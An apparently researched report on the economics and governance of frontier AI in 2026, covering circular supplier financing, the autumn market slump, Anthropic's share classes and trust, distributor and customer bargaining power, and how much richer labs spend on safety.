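The subsidy has limits, however. In the quarter to September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta each spent more on long-lived assets such as data centres than their operations brought in, according to a note by the brokerage JM Financial, summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank found the same at most of the large American cloud companies that year. These companies increasingly borrowed to cover the difference, and in October Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

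But they were short of cash mainly because they had chosen to build so much. They could slow construction and rely on their existing businesses, while a lab like OpenAI loses money on its main business. Investors noticed this difference in September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. Nvidia's shares fell more than 3 percent, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explained in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors had begun to distinguish companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it.

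### How suppliers' profits return to the labs

Chip makers and cloud companies invest part of their profits in the labs that buy from them. Critics call these deals circular. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are among the best documented:

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | About $18bn | Invested |
| Further financing from Amazon | Up to $15bn, in steps of $5bn | Promised, if Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity |
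| Anthropic's purchases from Amazon's cloud, to April 2036 | At least $110bn | Promised, whether or not Anthropic uses the services |
| Amazon's gains on its Anthropic stake, first quarter of 2026 | $16.8bn before tax | Mostly a higher valuation, not cash |

Press accounts differ on how much Amazon has invested in Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* gives $13 billion, with an option to invest another $20 billion. Hindustan Times gives $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) also gives $18 billion, citing Amazon's quarterly report. Both pairs of figures add up to $33 billion, so Amazon has probably invested $5 billion of the $20 billion since NDTV Profit's figures were current.

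Amazon invests in Anthropic, which buys computing power from Amazon to train and run Claude. Amazon records these payments as revenue, and it also earns a fee when its cloud customers use Claude. As Anthropic grows, other investors value it more highly, and Amazon records a gain on its shares. Fortune (2026) reported that $12.3 billion of Amazon's first-quarter gain came from marking up the stake after Anthropic's latest funding round.

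Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion and Anthropic spends all of it at Amazon, the investment would cover only 30 percent of Anthropic's $110 billion bill. Customers or other investors must supply at least $77 billion. No one can trace a particular dollar from Amazon to Anthropic and back, because Anthropic also raised money from many others and held far more cash than Amazon had given it.

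Suppliers can often invest more cheaply than outsiders. Suppose a cloud company invests 10 in a lab, which spends all 10 on the company's computing. If that computing costs 7 to provide, the company has given up 7 for shares priced at 10. But if it could have rented the same computers to somebody else for 10, as was often possible during the shortage of 2026, it loses this advantage and is making much the same bet on the lab's shares as any other investor.

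Nvidia's margins are higher, so it can recover more of what it invests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia has put about $30 billion into OpenAI. If OpenAI spent the whole sum on Nvidia chips it would not otherwise have bought, Nvidia would earn back about $22.5 billion in gross profit at its usual margin. If OpenAI would have bought the chips anyway, the investment would add nothing to Nvidia's gross profit.

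Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases, NDTV Profit reported. Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI couldn't, so it may never spend any of this money. But the guarantee helps OpenAI get computing capacity now, and it exposes Nvidia to the largest losses if OpenAI gets into trouble.

Some supplier funding may be hardest to get when a lab's revenue is low and it most needs the money. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). When Anthropic pays rent with notes, Broadcom adds the 9 percent interest to the debt, so after five years Anthropic would owe $1.54 billion for each $1 billion of rent paid this way.

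Supplier investment therefore weakens the claim that a lab must fail if other layers keep the profits. It also favours labs that suppliers want as customers, and a small lab with no prospect of placing a huge compute order has less to offer a chip maker. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that circular deals may increase concentration among model developers and infrastructure companies. Investment can also give a supplier influence over a lab, even without voting rights.

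### Fewer labs, less spending or slower progress?

If independent labs ran short of money, there could be fewer labs, less total frontier spending or slower progress. People who expect a lack of money to slow the race often assume that all three would happen together.

Suppose two independent labs and two labs inside large companies each spend 15 on training. If the large companies buy the independent labs and maintain all four budgets, the number of labs halves, but total spending stays at 60. The 2024 deals were much smaller, but they also moved researchers into companies that could afford more compute.

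If the independents close, total spending may fall, but each remaining lab may spend more. In the contest model, going from four equal firms to two cuts total spending by a third but raises each remaining firm's spending by a third. Progress might speed up if it depends on the largest single effort.

If labs are repeating one another's work, spending can also fall without slowing progress. Suppose four labs spend 15 units each, and 9 of those go to experiments that all four run in secret. They spend 60 in total but get only 33 worth of different research, 9 from the duplicated experiments and 6 from each lab's other work. Two labs spending 21 each, with the same 9 duplicated, would also produce 33, but for a total of 42, which is 30 percent less.

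A shortage of chips has a similar effect. If a struggling lab gives up its computing capacity while other developers are waiting for more, those developers can take it over, so the number of chips used for frontier models may hardly change.

Losing the independent labs could still slow the race somewhat. These labs may try ideas that large companies would reject, and they pressure those companies to keep up. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022, for example, pushed Google to speed up its own AI products. If the independents disappeared, Google and Meta might decide they could spend less without losing customers, and the share prices in September suggest that their investors might welcome it. How much they would cut is unknown, since they would still be competing with each other and with Chinese developers.

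### When investors lose confidence in the whole industry

When a distributor takes a lab's profit, that money can still go back into frontier AI. But if investors stop believing that customers will ever pay enough, there may be little money for any layer of the industry to pass on.

Suppose a lab gets 10 from outside investors and 5 from a chip maker each year, and spends all 15 on that company's chips. If the outside investors leave, chip sales fall from 15 to 5. At a 75 percent gross margin, the chip maker loses 7.5 of gross profit, more than it was investing in the lab. If it then stops investing too, the lab's spending falls to zero. The circular funding that supported the boom therefore makes the fall in spending 50 percent larger, 15 instead of 10.

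The market came closer to this in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 10 percent in the week of Anthropic's share sale, its worst week since March 2020. By 25 November, an index of chip companies was more than 43 percent below its June peak, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*. The 2031 bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, yielded almost 18 percent a year, which meant lenders saw a serious risk that it wouldn't repay them.

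Investors also worried about the suppliers that fund labs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned that month, and Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* that this raised concern about the company's role in financing other AI firms. The board reinstated him on 23 November. In the chip maker example, the lab would lose a third of its money if such support ended.

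OpenAI had the most to fear from these doubts. It had sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but CNBC reported that by mid-November it had raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion. The Financial Times later reported that it was having difficulty closing a $20 billion round. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* put its quarterly operating loss at around $13.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below an internal target.

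OpenAI still wasn't about to run out of money. It said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If all of that was available to spend, it would cover losses of $13.5 billion a quarter for more than two years. But OpenAI had also committed to spend about $750 billion on compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly to the end of 2030, that would cost roughly $180 billion a year, more than three times its annualised revenue. Unless its revenue grew much faster, it would need to raise more money from investors or get suppliers to renegotiate.

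Other evidence makes a general collapse seem less likely. OpenAI's new valuation was 47 percent above its March valuation, and Anthropic raised a record sum from the public. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on 25 November but were 45 percent above that price by early December. According to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), AI shares had also fallen and recovered several times earlier in the year, including after Kimi K3's release in July.

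AI companies' earnings remained strong, so JM Financial's analysts attributed the falling share prices to higher borrowing costs, political opposition to data centres and doubts about how companies were funding them. The four largest American cloud companies were expected to spend about $730 billion on long-lived assets in 2026 and $935 billion in 2027. That forecast could prove wrong, and the companies were due to start giving their own 2027 figures in late January.

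A deep enough crash would probably leave fewer independent labs and reduce total frontier spending. Progress could slow later than spending, or by less, because finished data centres would keep running, labs would still owe money for computing they had already ordered, and survivors could buy chips cheaply from failed rivals. Croucher argues that the technology could thrive even if many of the companies financing it falter. The larger effect on progress might come a few years later, when labs need data centres that nobody was willing to fund during the crash.

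## Who gains control of frontier AI as profits move between layers?

Control of frontier AI only loosely follows profits. A lab with plenty of money can refuse the demands of investors and suppliers, and a company that controls access to customers can set terms for the labs that need that access. But share classes, contracts and governments can limit how much control money brings. Amazon and Google, for example, together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have almost no say in its shareholder votes.

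Control here means the power to make or block decisions about what a lab trains, when it releases the result, who may use it, and on what terms. Several organisations can share these decisions for a single model. When an insurer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic has decided what to train and when to release it, but Amazon handles the sale and billing. A government can overrule both companies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models, and it could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone, according to a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

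### Could one lab end up with most of the profits?

A frontier model costs the same to train whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that this may push the industry towards a few large labs, or even one. Serving an extra customer costs little compared with training, and a single model can do many jobs, so the lab with the most customers can spend the least on training per customer.

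If all the labs together earn a gross profit of 100 a year, and each must spend 20 a year on training to stay at the frontier, the market can support five labs. The table shows what happens if the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year, which is close to the historical growth rate of training compute spending that Korinek and Vipra cite.

| Year | Cost per lab | Gross profit if it doubles each year | Labs it can support | Gross profit if it triples each year | Labs it can support |
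|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| 1 | 60 | 200 | 3 | 300 | 5 |
| 2 | 180 | 400 | 2 | 900 | 5 |
| 3 | 540 | 800 | 1 | 2,700 | 5 |

Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, much faster than training costs have tended to grow. But a single lab's revenue can grow that quickly partly by taking customers from other labs.

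A leading developer can also extend its lead by using data from its users to improve its next model. Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of better models, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can even benefit if extra data quickly becomes less useful. They also expect many users to stay with a familiar product. But labs lack the network effects that helped social media companies dominate.

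Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop, particular to AI, in which a lab with a better internal model can use it to do research faster. Suppose a lab is three months ahead, and its model lets it do in 10 months what takes a rival 12. After a year, the lab has done work that would take the rival 14.4 months, so its lead has grown to 5.4 months. The lead would keep growing unless each new advance became much harder than the last.

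The industry has not followed that path so far. In their first draft, circulated in September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 had a large lead. Just over a year later, 16 labs had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. Users comparing answers from the top two models would have preferred the leader's only about 55 percent of the time. xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

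Epoch AI's later figures show the same pattern. The lead on its capabilities index, which combines many test results into one score, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, about once every seven weeks. When the lead changes that often, the leading lab can't easily dictate terms to customers, who can wait for the next release or switch to a rival.

But frequent changes in the lead don't prove that control is widely spread. Three companies could trade first place 17 times without any other company taking the lead. A ranking of released models also leaves out models that labs keep for their own researchers, where the research feedback loop would show up first.

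A small number of firms also doesn't prove that any of them has much power over prices or access. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper about chokepoints in the supply chain, draws on earlier economic work to argue that concentration alone is an unreliable measure of market power. A firm may have grown large because it is better, and the relevant market may be wider or narrower than the one measured. Three labs with similar models may have to compete hard for customers, while the only supplier of a small but essential part can set a high price.

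### Who would be in charge of a profitable Anthropic?

If profits do stay with the labs, control depends on who governs each lab. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made its arrangements unusually visible. It has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share | Yes |
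| F | Seven co-founders, through one jointly held share | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic release a model its managers have held back. Even if all the other voting shares are cast in favor, the proposal gets 49.9 percent of the vote, and the founders can defeat it with their Class F share. Any four of the seven founders decide how to vote that share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out, so four people can outvote everyone else on such matters.

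The founders have less power over the board. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the founders have enough votes to choose the other three. Those three can win a board vote only if at least one of the trust's four sides with them.

The board can replace the chief executive, but it doesn't run training or decide on each release, so Dario Amodei and his managers have day-to-day control. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

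The trust may have less power than one would expect from its four seats. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, with little sign of a special focus on AI safety. He adds that employees' Class E votes depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most say in overruling the trust would generally be those who have pledged the most.

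Control will change again when the founders leave. Once most of them have gone and the Class F share has expired, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, KSL reported. An outsider who bought most of the voting shares could then replace only some directors each year. The trust would become more powerful, because no founder bloc would remain to oppose it.

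The people in charge still have a financial reason to care about profit. Each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express, whose count includes some options and unvested awards. At the $83 offer price, each holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That would still leave each of them with about $4 billion, and the charities would also gain from a higher share price.

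Expected profit probably helped Anthropic's founders keep control. In November 2026, investors paid $107.3 billion for new and existing shares, including $26 billion from business partners such as Nvidia, Broadcom and Microsoft. The public's shares cannot outvote the founders, and the partners' shares carry no ordinary votes. A company with worse prospects would have struggled to raise so much on those terms. If Anthropic needed more money after a long slump, new investors could ask for a say in its decisions in return.

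Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic show how far ownership and voting power can differ. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.7 percent of Anthropic's capital stock and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Before the sale, Hindustan Times put Amazon's stake at roughly 9 percent, using a broader count that included shares Anthropic may have to issue later. The two companies' Class N shares generally gain votes when sold to an unrelated buyer, but those votes would come out of the 49.9 percent held by other shareholders, and the founders would still have 50.1 percent.

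Both companies also have influence over Anthropic because they sell it computing power and sell Claude to their customers. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic that these relationships could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". A supplier doesn't need voting power to delay a training run, because it can deliver new chips to a rival first.

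Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The voting rules make it more credible that Anthropic would keep this promise under pressure from shareholders, but they don't protect the company from a supplier who controls the chips or from a government order like the one that summer.

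Who controls frontier AI depends as much on how the company receiving the profits is governed as on which layer it is in. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic, where seven people share the founders' votes, with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the power. When Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, money moves from a lab with a trust and a founders' group to a rival that one person controls.

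### How better alternatives give a distributor power

A distribution owner's power over a lab depends on what each could earn without the other. Suppose a lab and a phone maker can earn 100 a year together by putting the lab's model on the phone. Without a deal, the lab would earn 20 by selling directly to the public, and the phone maker would earn 50 with a weaker model. Neither will accept less than it could earn alone.

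The two fallbacks add up to 70, so a deal creates an extra 30. If the companies split that equally, each gets its fallback plus 15, which gives the lab 35 and the phone maker 65. The phone maker gets more because it has the larger fallback, even though the product needs both companies.

| Situation | Lab's fallback | Phone maker's fallback | Lab gets | Phone maker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
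| The lab's own app becomes popular | 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| A rival lab offers a model almost as good | 20 | 70 | 25 | 75 |
| Both changes happen | 40 | 70 | No deal | No deal |

Each point added to a company's fallback raises its share by half a point and lowers the other's by the same amount. In the last row, the companies can earn 110 apart but only 100 together, so they have no reason to make a deal. The equal split is an assumption. If the phone maker were more patient and took two thirds of the extra 30, the lab would get 30 and the phone maker 70.

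Companies can also bargain over control, and a company may end up with more money but less power. Suppose the fallbacks stay at 20 and 50, but the companies also have to agree on who decides when new models reach the phone. Making that decision is worth 10 to the lab. If it is worth only 4 to the phone maker, the lab keeps it and accepts 30 in money, 5 less than before. If it is worth 15 to the phone maker, the phone maker takes it, and the lab receives 42.5 in money but no longer controls when its models reach the phone.

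Neither company's numbers include the public's interest. If an early release would cause 50 of harm to other people, control of the decision still goes to whichever company values it more. Higher profits for labs make AI safer in this way only if labs care more about safe release than distributors do and are willing to give up money for it.

Anthropic's payments to cloud companies suggest that distributors have been taking a larger share of the Claude sales they handle. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google collected about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude sales that passed through them in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the cloud companies' share may have been as high as about 35 cents, though some of that money may have gone to other sales partners.

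### Apple, Microsoft and Cursor

Apple has one of the best bargaining positions of any distributor, because it decides which software comes built into the iPhone. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year. By comparison, court records show that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

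Apple could have turned to OpenAI or Anthropic, or kept working on its own models, which helps explain why it paid so little for a frontier model. But Google also had good alternatives to a deal with Apple, since it can reach billions of people through Android phones and its search engine. An independent lab without those products would have had worse alternatives. Apple's choice of Google also left independent labs with one fewer way to reach a large part of the public.

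The agreement divides the four decisions between the companies. Google decides what to train and when a new Gemini is ready. Apple decides which requests from iPhone users reach the model and runs the resulting features on its own devices and servers. Apple could hold a model back from its customers, but it can't stop Google from training it or selling it elsewhere.

Microsoft once had much more power over OpenAI. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and a developer of competing models. They warned that Microsoft could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI. In terms of the bargaining example, OpenAI had a low fallback because it couldn't switch to another cloud provider.

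Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their ties. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI at that point. Under revised terms announced in April 2026, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, and Microsoft keeps a now non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

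These changes improved OpenAI's alternatives, but Microsoft is well protected too. If the companies fell out, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's technology for years, and it also sells Claude. The licence affects access to models as well as the division of profits, because a customer refused by one company may be able to get the same model from the other.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a popular coding assistant, shows a lab using its power over an application firm. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. The purchase had put Cursor under the same owner as SpaceXAI, an OpenAI competitor. OpenAI was prepared to lose a large customer, which might have been harder for a lab that badly needed revenue.

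Access to other labs' models limited the damage to Cursor. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, noted that Cursor offers models from several labs, including Anthropic, Google and xAI. If a coding assistant earns 100 with every lab's models and 90 without OpenAI's, losing OpenAI's models reduces its earnings by 10. If it had relied entirely on OpenAI's models, it could lose nearly all its earnings.

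The case also makes it harder to add up power layer by layer. SpaceX gained an application firm and its customers, but the firm lost access to one of the leading labs as a result. Korinek and Vipra warn that companies operating in several layers can shut rivals out of inputs or sales channels, but here the rival lab cut off access first. Korinek and Vipra also note that such mergers can lower prices, since a single company has no reason to add a profit margin twice, so a purchase like this one isn't necessarily bad for customers.

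### Customers that can walk away

Application firms can also hold power over labs. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or roughly $550 million. According to 程, some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but nobody has confirmed this. If the guess is right, both customers also sold access to rival models and could have steered users away from Claude while keeping their own products running. 程 wrote that many of Anthropic's other large customers have no long-term contract, so they can leave at any time.

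Anthropic depended less on any single customer in 2026. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months, and none accounted for more than 10 percent, ITPro reported. Those five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each in that time. If a customer of that size had left and Anthropic had saved only the roughly 15 percent of revenue that it spends on serving customers, its operating loss for the period would have grown by about $1.4 billion, more than doubling.

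A customer of that size can ask for lower prices, reserved capacity or early access to new models. It can also influence what a lab trains its models to do. If coding assistants bring in billions of dollars, a lab has a strong reason to make its next model better at writing software, even if customers have no direct say in training. This pressure could improve safety, since a bank might insist on stricter safeguards, or weaken it, since a software firm might complain that the model refuses too many requests.

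An application firm has limited power over a lab because it can't order the lab to train or withhold a model. It can only take its business to another lab, and threatening to do so works best when that lab has spare capacity and a model that is nearly as good. During the compute shortage of 2026, a lab already turning customers away could more easily let one go. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which competes with some of the firms that buy its models, so a dissatisfied customer might lose its own users to Anthropic.

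### One dominant provider or many small ones

Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a near-monopoly at any layer of the AI industry could weaken the government's ability to protect national security, because the dominant provider might become too big to fail. Regulators' threats to shut such a company down would carry little weight, since the company would know that the country can't manage without it.

Suppose a regulator expects a faulty model to cause 30 units of harm over the next month. If one lab serves most businesses and shutting down its model would cost them 80 units, a regulator that compares only these two numbers will leave it running. If the lab served a quarter as many businesses, the shutdown would cost 20 and be worthwhile. Shutting down the large lab's model would also be worthwhile if its customers could switch to another model and cut their losses by three quarters, to 20.

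Some companies already depend heavily on one provider. ITPro cites a Zapier survey of 500 American executives in which 47 percent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI provider shut off its service the next day. Zapier sells tools that connect different software, so it benefits from concern about relying on a single vendor. The executives may also have exaggerated the disruption or not tested their backup plans.

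The blocking order that summer was a partial test of whether a major lab had become too big for a government to interrupt. Anthropic's top models went offline for everyone, and the executive quoted by ITPro said that teams prepared to lose a vendor barely noticed, while others had to scramble. This suggests that a major lab was not yet too big to interrupt, but a longer outage would have been harder to absorb because the other labs would have needed enough spare chips to serve Anthropic's customers.

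A lab could also become too big to fail without dominating its market. Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars over the coming years, so its collapse would hurt cloud companies, chip makers and their lenders. A government might rescue it to protect those companies even if customers could easily switch to another model. This is an inference from how governments have treated large banks, and it hasn't yet been tested with an AI lab.

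Korinek and Vipra worry about a more extreme outcome. If AI became able to do almost any intellectual work, they argue, whoever controlled it could gain enormous social and political power as well as money. The government would then depend on a company it might not be able to resist.

Gertz and Kilcrease caution that if the industry were split among many developers, governments would find it harder to control access to powerful AI, and companies would find it harder to agree on safe practices. Suppose each developer has a 95 percent chance of keeping to an agreed precaution, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep to it is 86 percent with three developers and 36 percent with 20. If a single lapse could cause a disaster, the larger group is much more dangerous.

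That calculation overstates the advantage of a small group of labs if its members copy one another's mistakes, or if one very powerful lab can do more harm than a small one. Having several developers also gives outsiders a way to check claims, since rivals have the skill and motive to expose a faulty model. The best number of labs therefore depends on whether a lapse by any one of many developers is more likely than an abuse of power by one that nobody can replace.

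Measures that spread power can also make dangerous models harder to contain. Korinek and Vipra note that publishing a model's weights helps competition, but would no longer be feasible if the model posed severe safety risks. A distributor can drop a lab and a lab can cut off a customer, but neither can take back a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

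## Do richer AI labs do more safety work?

Richer AI labs probably spend more dollars on safety, but there is no sign that they spend a larger share of their budgets on it. The public evidence is thin. Anthropic has published the share of its research compute that went to safety in one week of 2026, and no other frontier lab appears to publish a comparable figure. Safety grades aren't closely correlated with company wealth. A study of airlines found that less profitable companies had more accidents, which is a reason to worry about struggling labs but a weaker reason to expect very rich ones to be especially safe.

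### The amount and the share

A rich lab can do more safety work than a poorer one even if it spends a much smaller share of its budget on safety. In this hypothetical comparison, capability work means research that makes models able to do more.

| | Smaller lab | Richer lab |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $5bn | $40bn |
| Share spent on safety | 10% | 3% |
| Safety work | $0.5bn | $1.2bn |
| Capability work | $4.5bn | $38.8bn |
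| Capability work per $1 of safety work | $9 | $32 |

Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on the type of safety work. Some safety work costs about the same however big the lab is. If it costs $0.8 billion to find a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its overseers, only the richer lab can pay for it. Everyone can then use the method if that lab publishes it.

Other safety work grows with the number of models, products and AI agents that a lab has to check. Suppose each $1 billion of capability work requires $50 million of testing and repairs. The smaller lab needs $225 million and has $275 million left over. The richer lab needs $1.94 billion but has only $1.2 billion. The richer lab could therefore make the more important discoveries and still fall further behind in checking its own models.

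### When safety work also improves the product

Safety spending is hard to measure because much safety work also makes products more reliable. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI systems do what people want. The method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, later helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

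Suppose a lab spends 5 percent of its research budget on safety work with little commercial value, such as testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon, 15 percent on work that helps both safety and sales, and 80 percent on capability. The lab can report a safety share of 5 percent or 20 percent, depending on whether it counts the second category. A lab under pressure to look responsible would prefer the larger number.

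Security causes the same difficulty. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That equals almost 3 percent of the roughly 5,300 employees that thezvi found in the company's prospectus, and those engineers could have been building features instead. Better security can stop a criminal from stealing a model, but better reliability may only mean that Claude is offline less often. Business customers want all of it, so the move shows that Anthropic was willing to delay some product work, but not how much it would spend on precautions that no customer asked for.

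### What the labs disclose

The most useful figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a blog post from September 2026. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic described both figures as conservative because it classed work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the week ran from 13 to 20 July, and safety work included alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (studying how they work inside) and evaluations.

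Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost roughly $5.9 billion to $6.6 billion in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, a rough estimate is 6 percent of that, or about $350 million to $400 million. That is between 2 and 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year.

Anthropic's safety budget has probably grown in dollars. In the first half of 2025, the company spent at least $1.2 billion on the same kinds of compute. If the real total was close to that, safety would have needed about 30 percent of it to match the lower estimate for 2026, and Anthropic has published nothing to suggest a share that high. There is no earlier safety percentage to compare with the 6 percent, so outsiders cannot tell whether the share rose or fell as the company became richer.

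One week is also a small sample. If a large training run used 40 percent of research compute that week, safety's share would have been 10 percent without that run. Compute also doesn't measure all of the effort. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model, and some of it depends more on human expertise, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains. For example, a team of twenty people reading a model's answers might find something important while using almost no compute.

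Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed before the public filing, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company did say in the draft that the returns on safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that the public version includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic and social effects. That work may be valuable, but it is not research on making models safe.

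Outside estimates don't show how much labs spend on safety. Epoch AI divides the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. Anthropic has suggested that other labs publish regular measurements like its own, but labs have no standard method for making them. Until they agree on one, a lab that reports 15 percent may be doing less safety work than one that reports 6 percent.

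### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI once made a promise more specific than any of these disclosures. In July 2023, it announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over four years. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team.

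Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported later that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly throughout this period, so a shrinking business can't explain the team's shortage of compute.

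The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute secured by July 2023. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew more than ninefold in the two years to the end of 2025, so a fifth of what it had at the end of 2023 was about 2 percent of the later total. The figure depends on whether "secured" included machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. A percentage promise grows with the lab only if it applies to the compute the lab has each year, and outsiders can check it only if the lab says what counts.

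### Safety grades and company wealth

Without spending figures, the closest thing to a comparison across companies is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. The table lists them alongside the scores from the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and each developer's main source of money.

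| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Investors, who valued it at $965bn in May 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Investors, who valued it at about $850bn in March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Google's search and advertising profits |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Advertising profits |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Investors in a smaller listed company |
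| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | A large online retail and cloud business |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | SpaceX, valued at about $1.75tn in June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | A Chinese trading firm |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | Investors, who put in €1.7bn in September 2025 |

The richest companies are spread through the table. Google and Meta can both pay for safety work out of existing profits, but Google scored 2.01 and Meta 1.32. SpaceX had just raised about $86 billion from its share sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and its AI division, xAI, ranked third from last. The sale came only weeks before the index, though, so xAI had little time to spend any of the money on safety.

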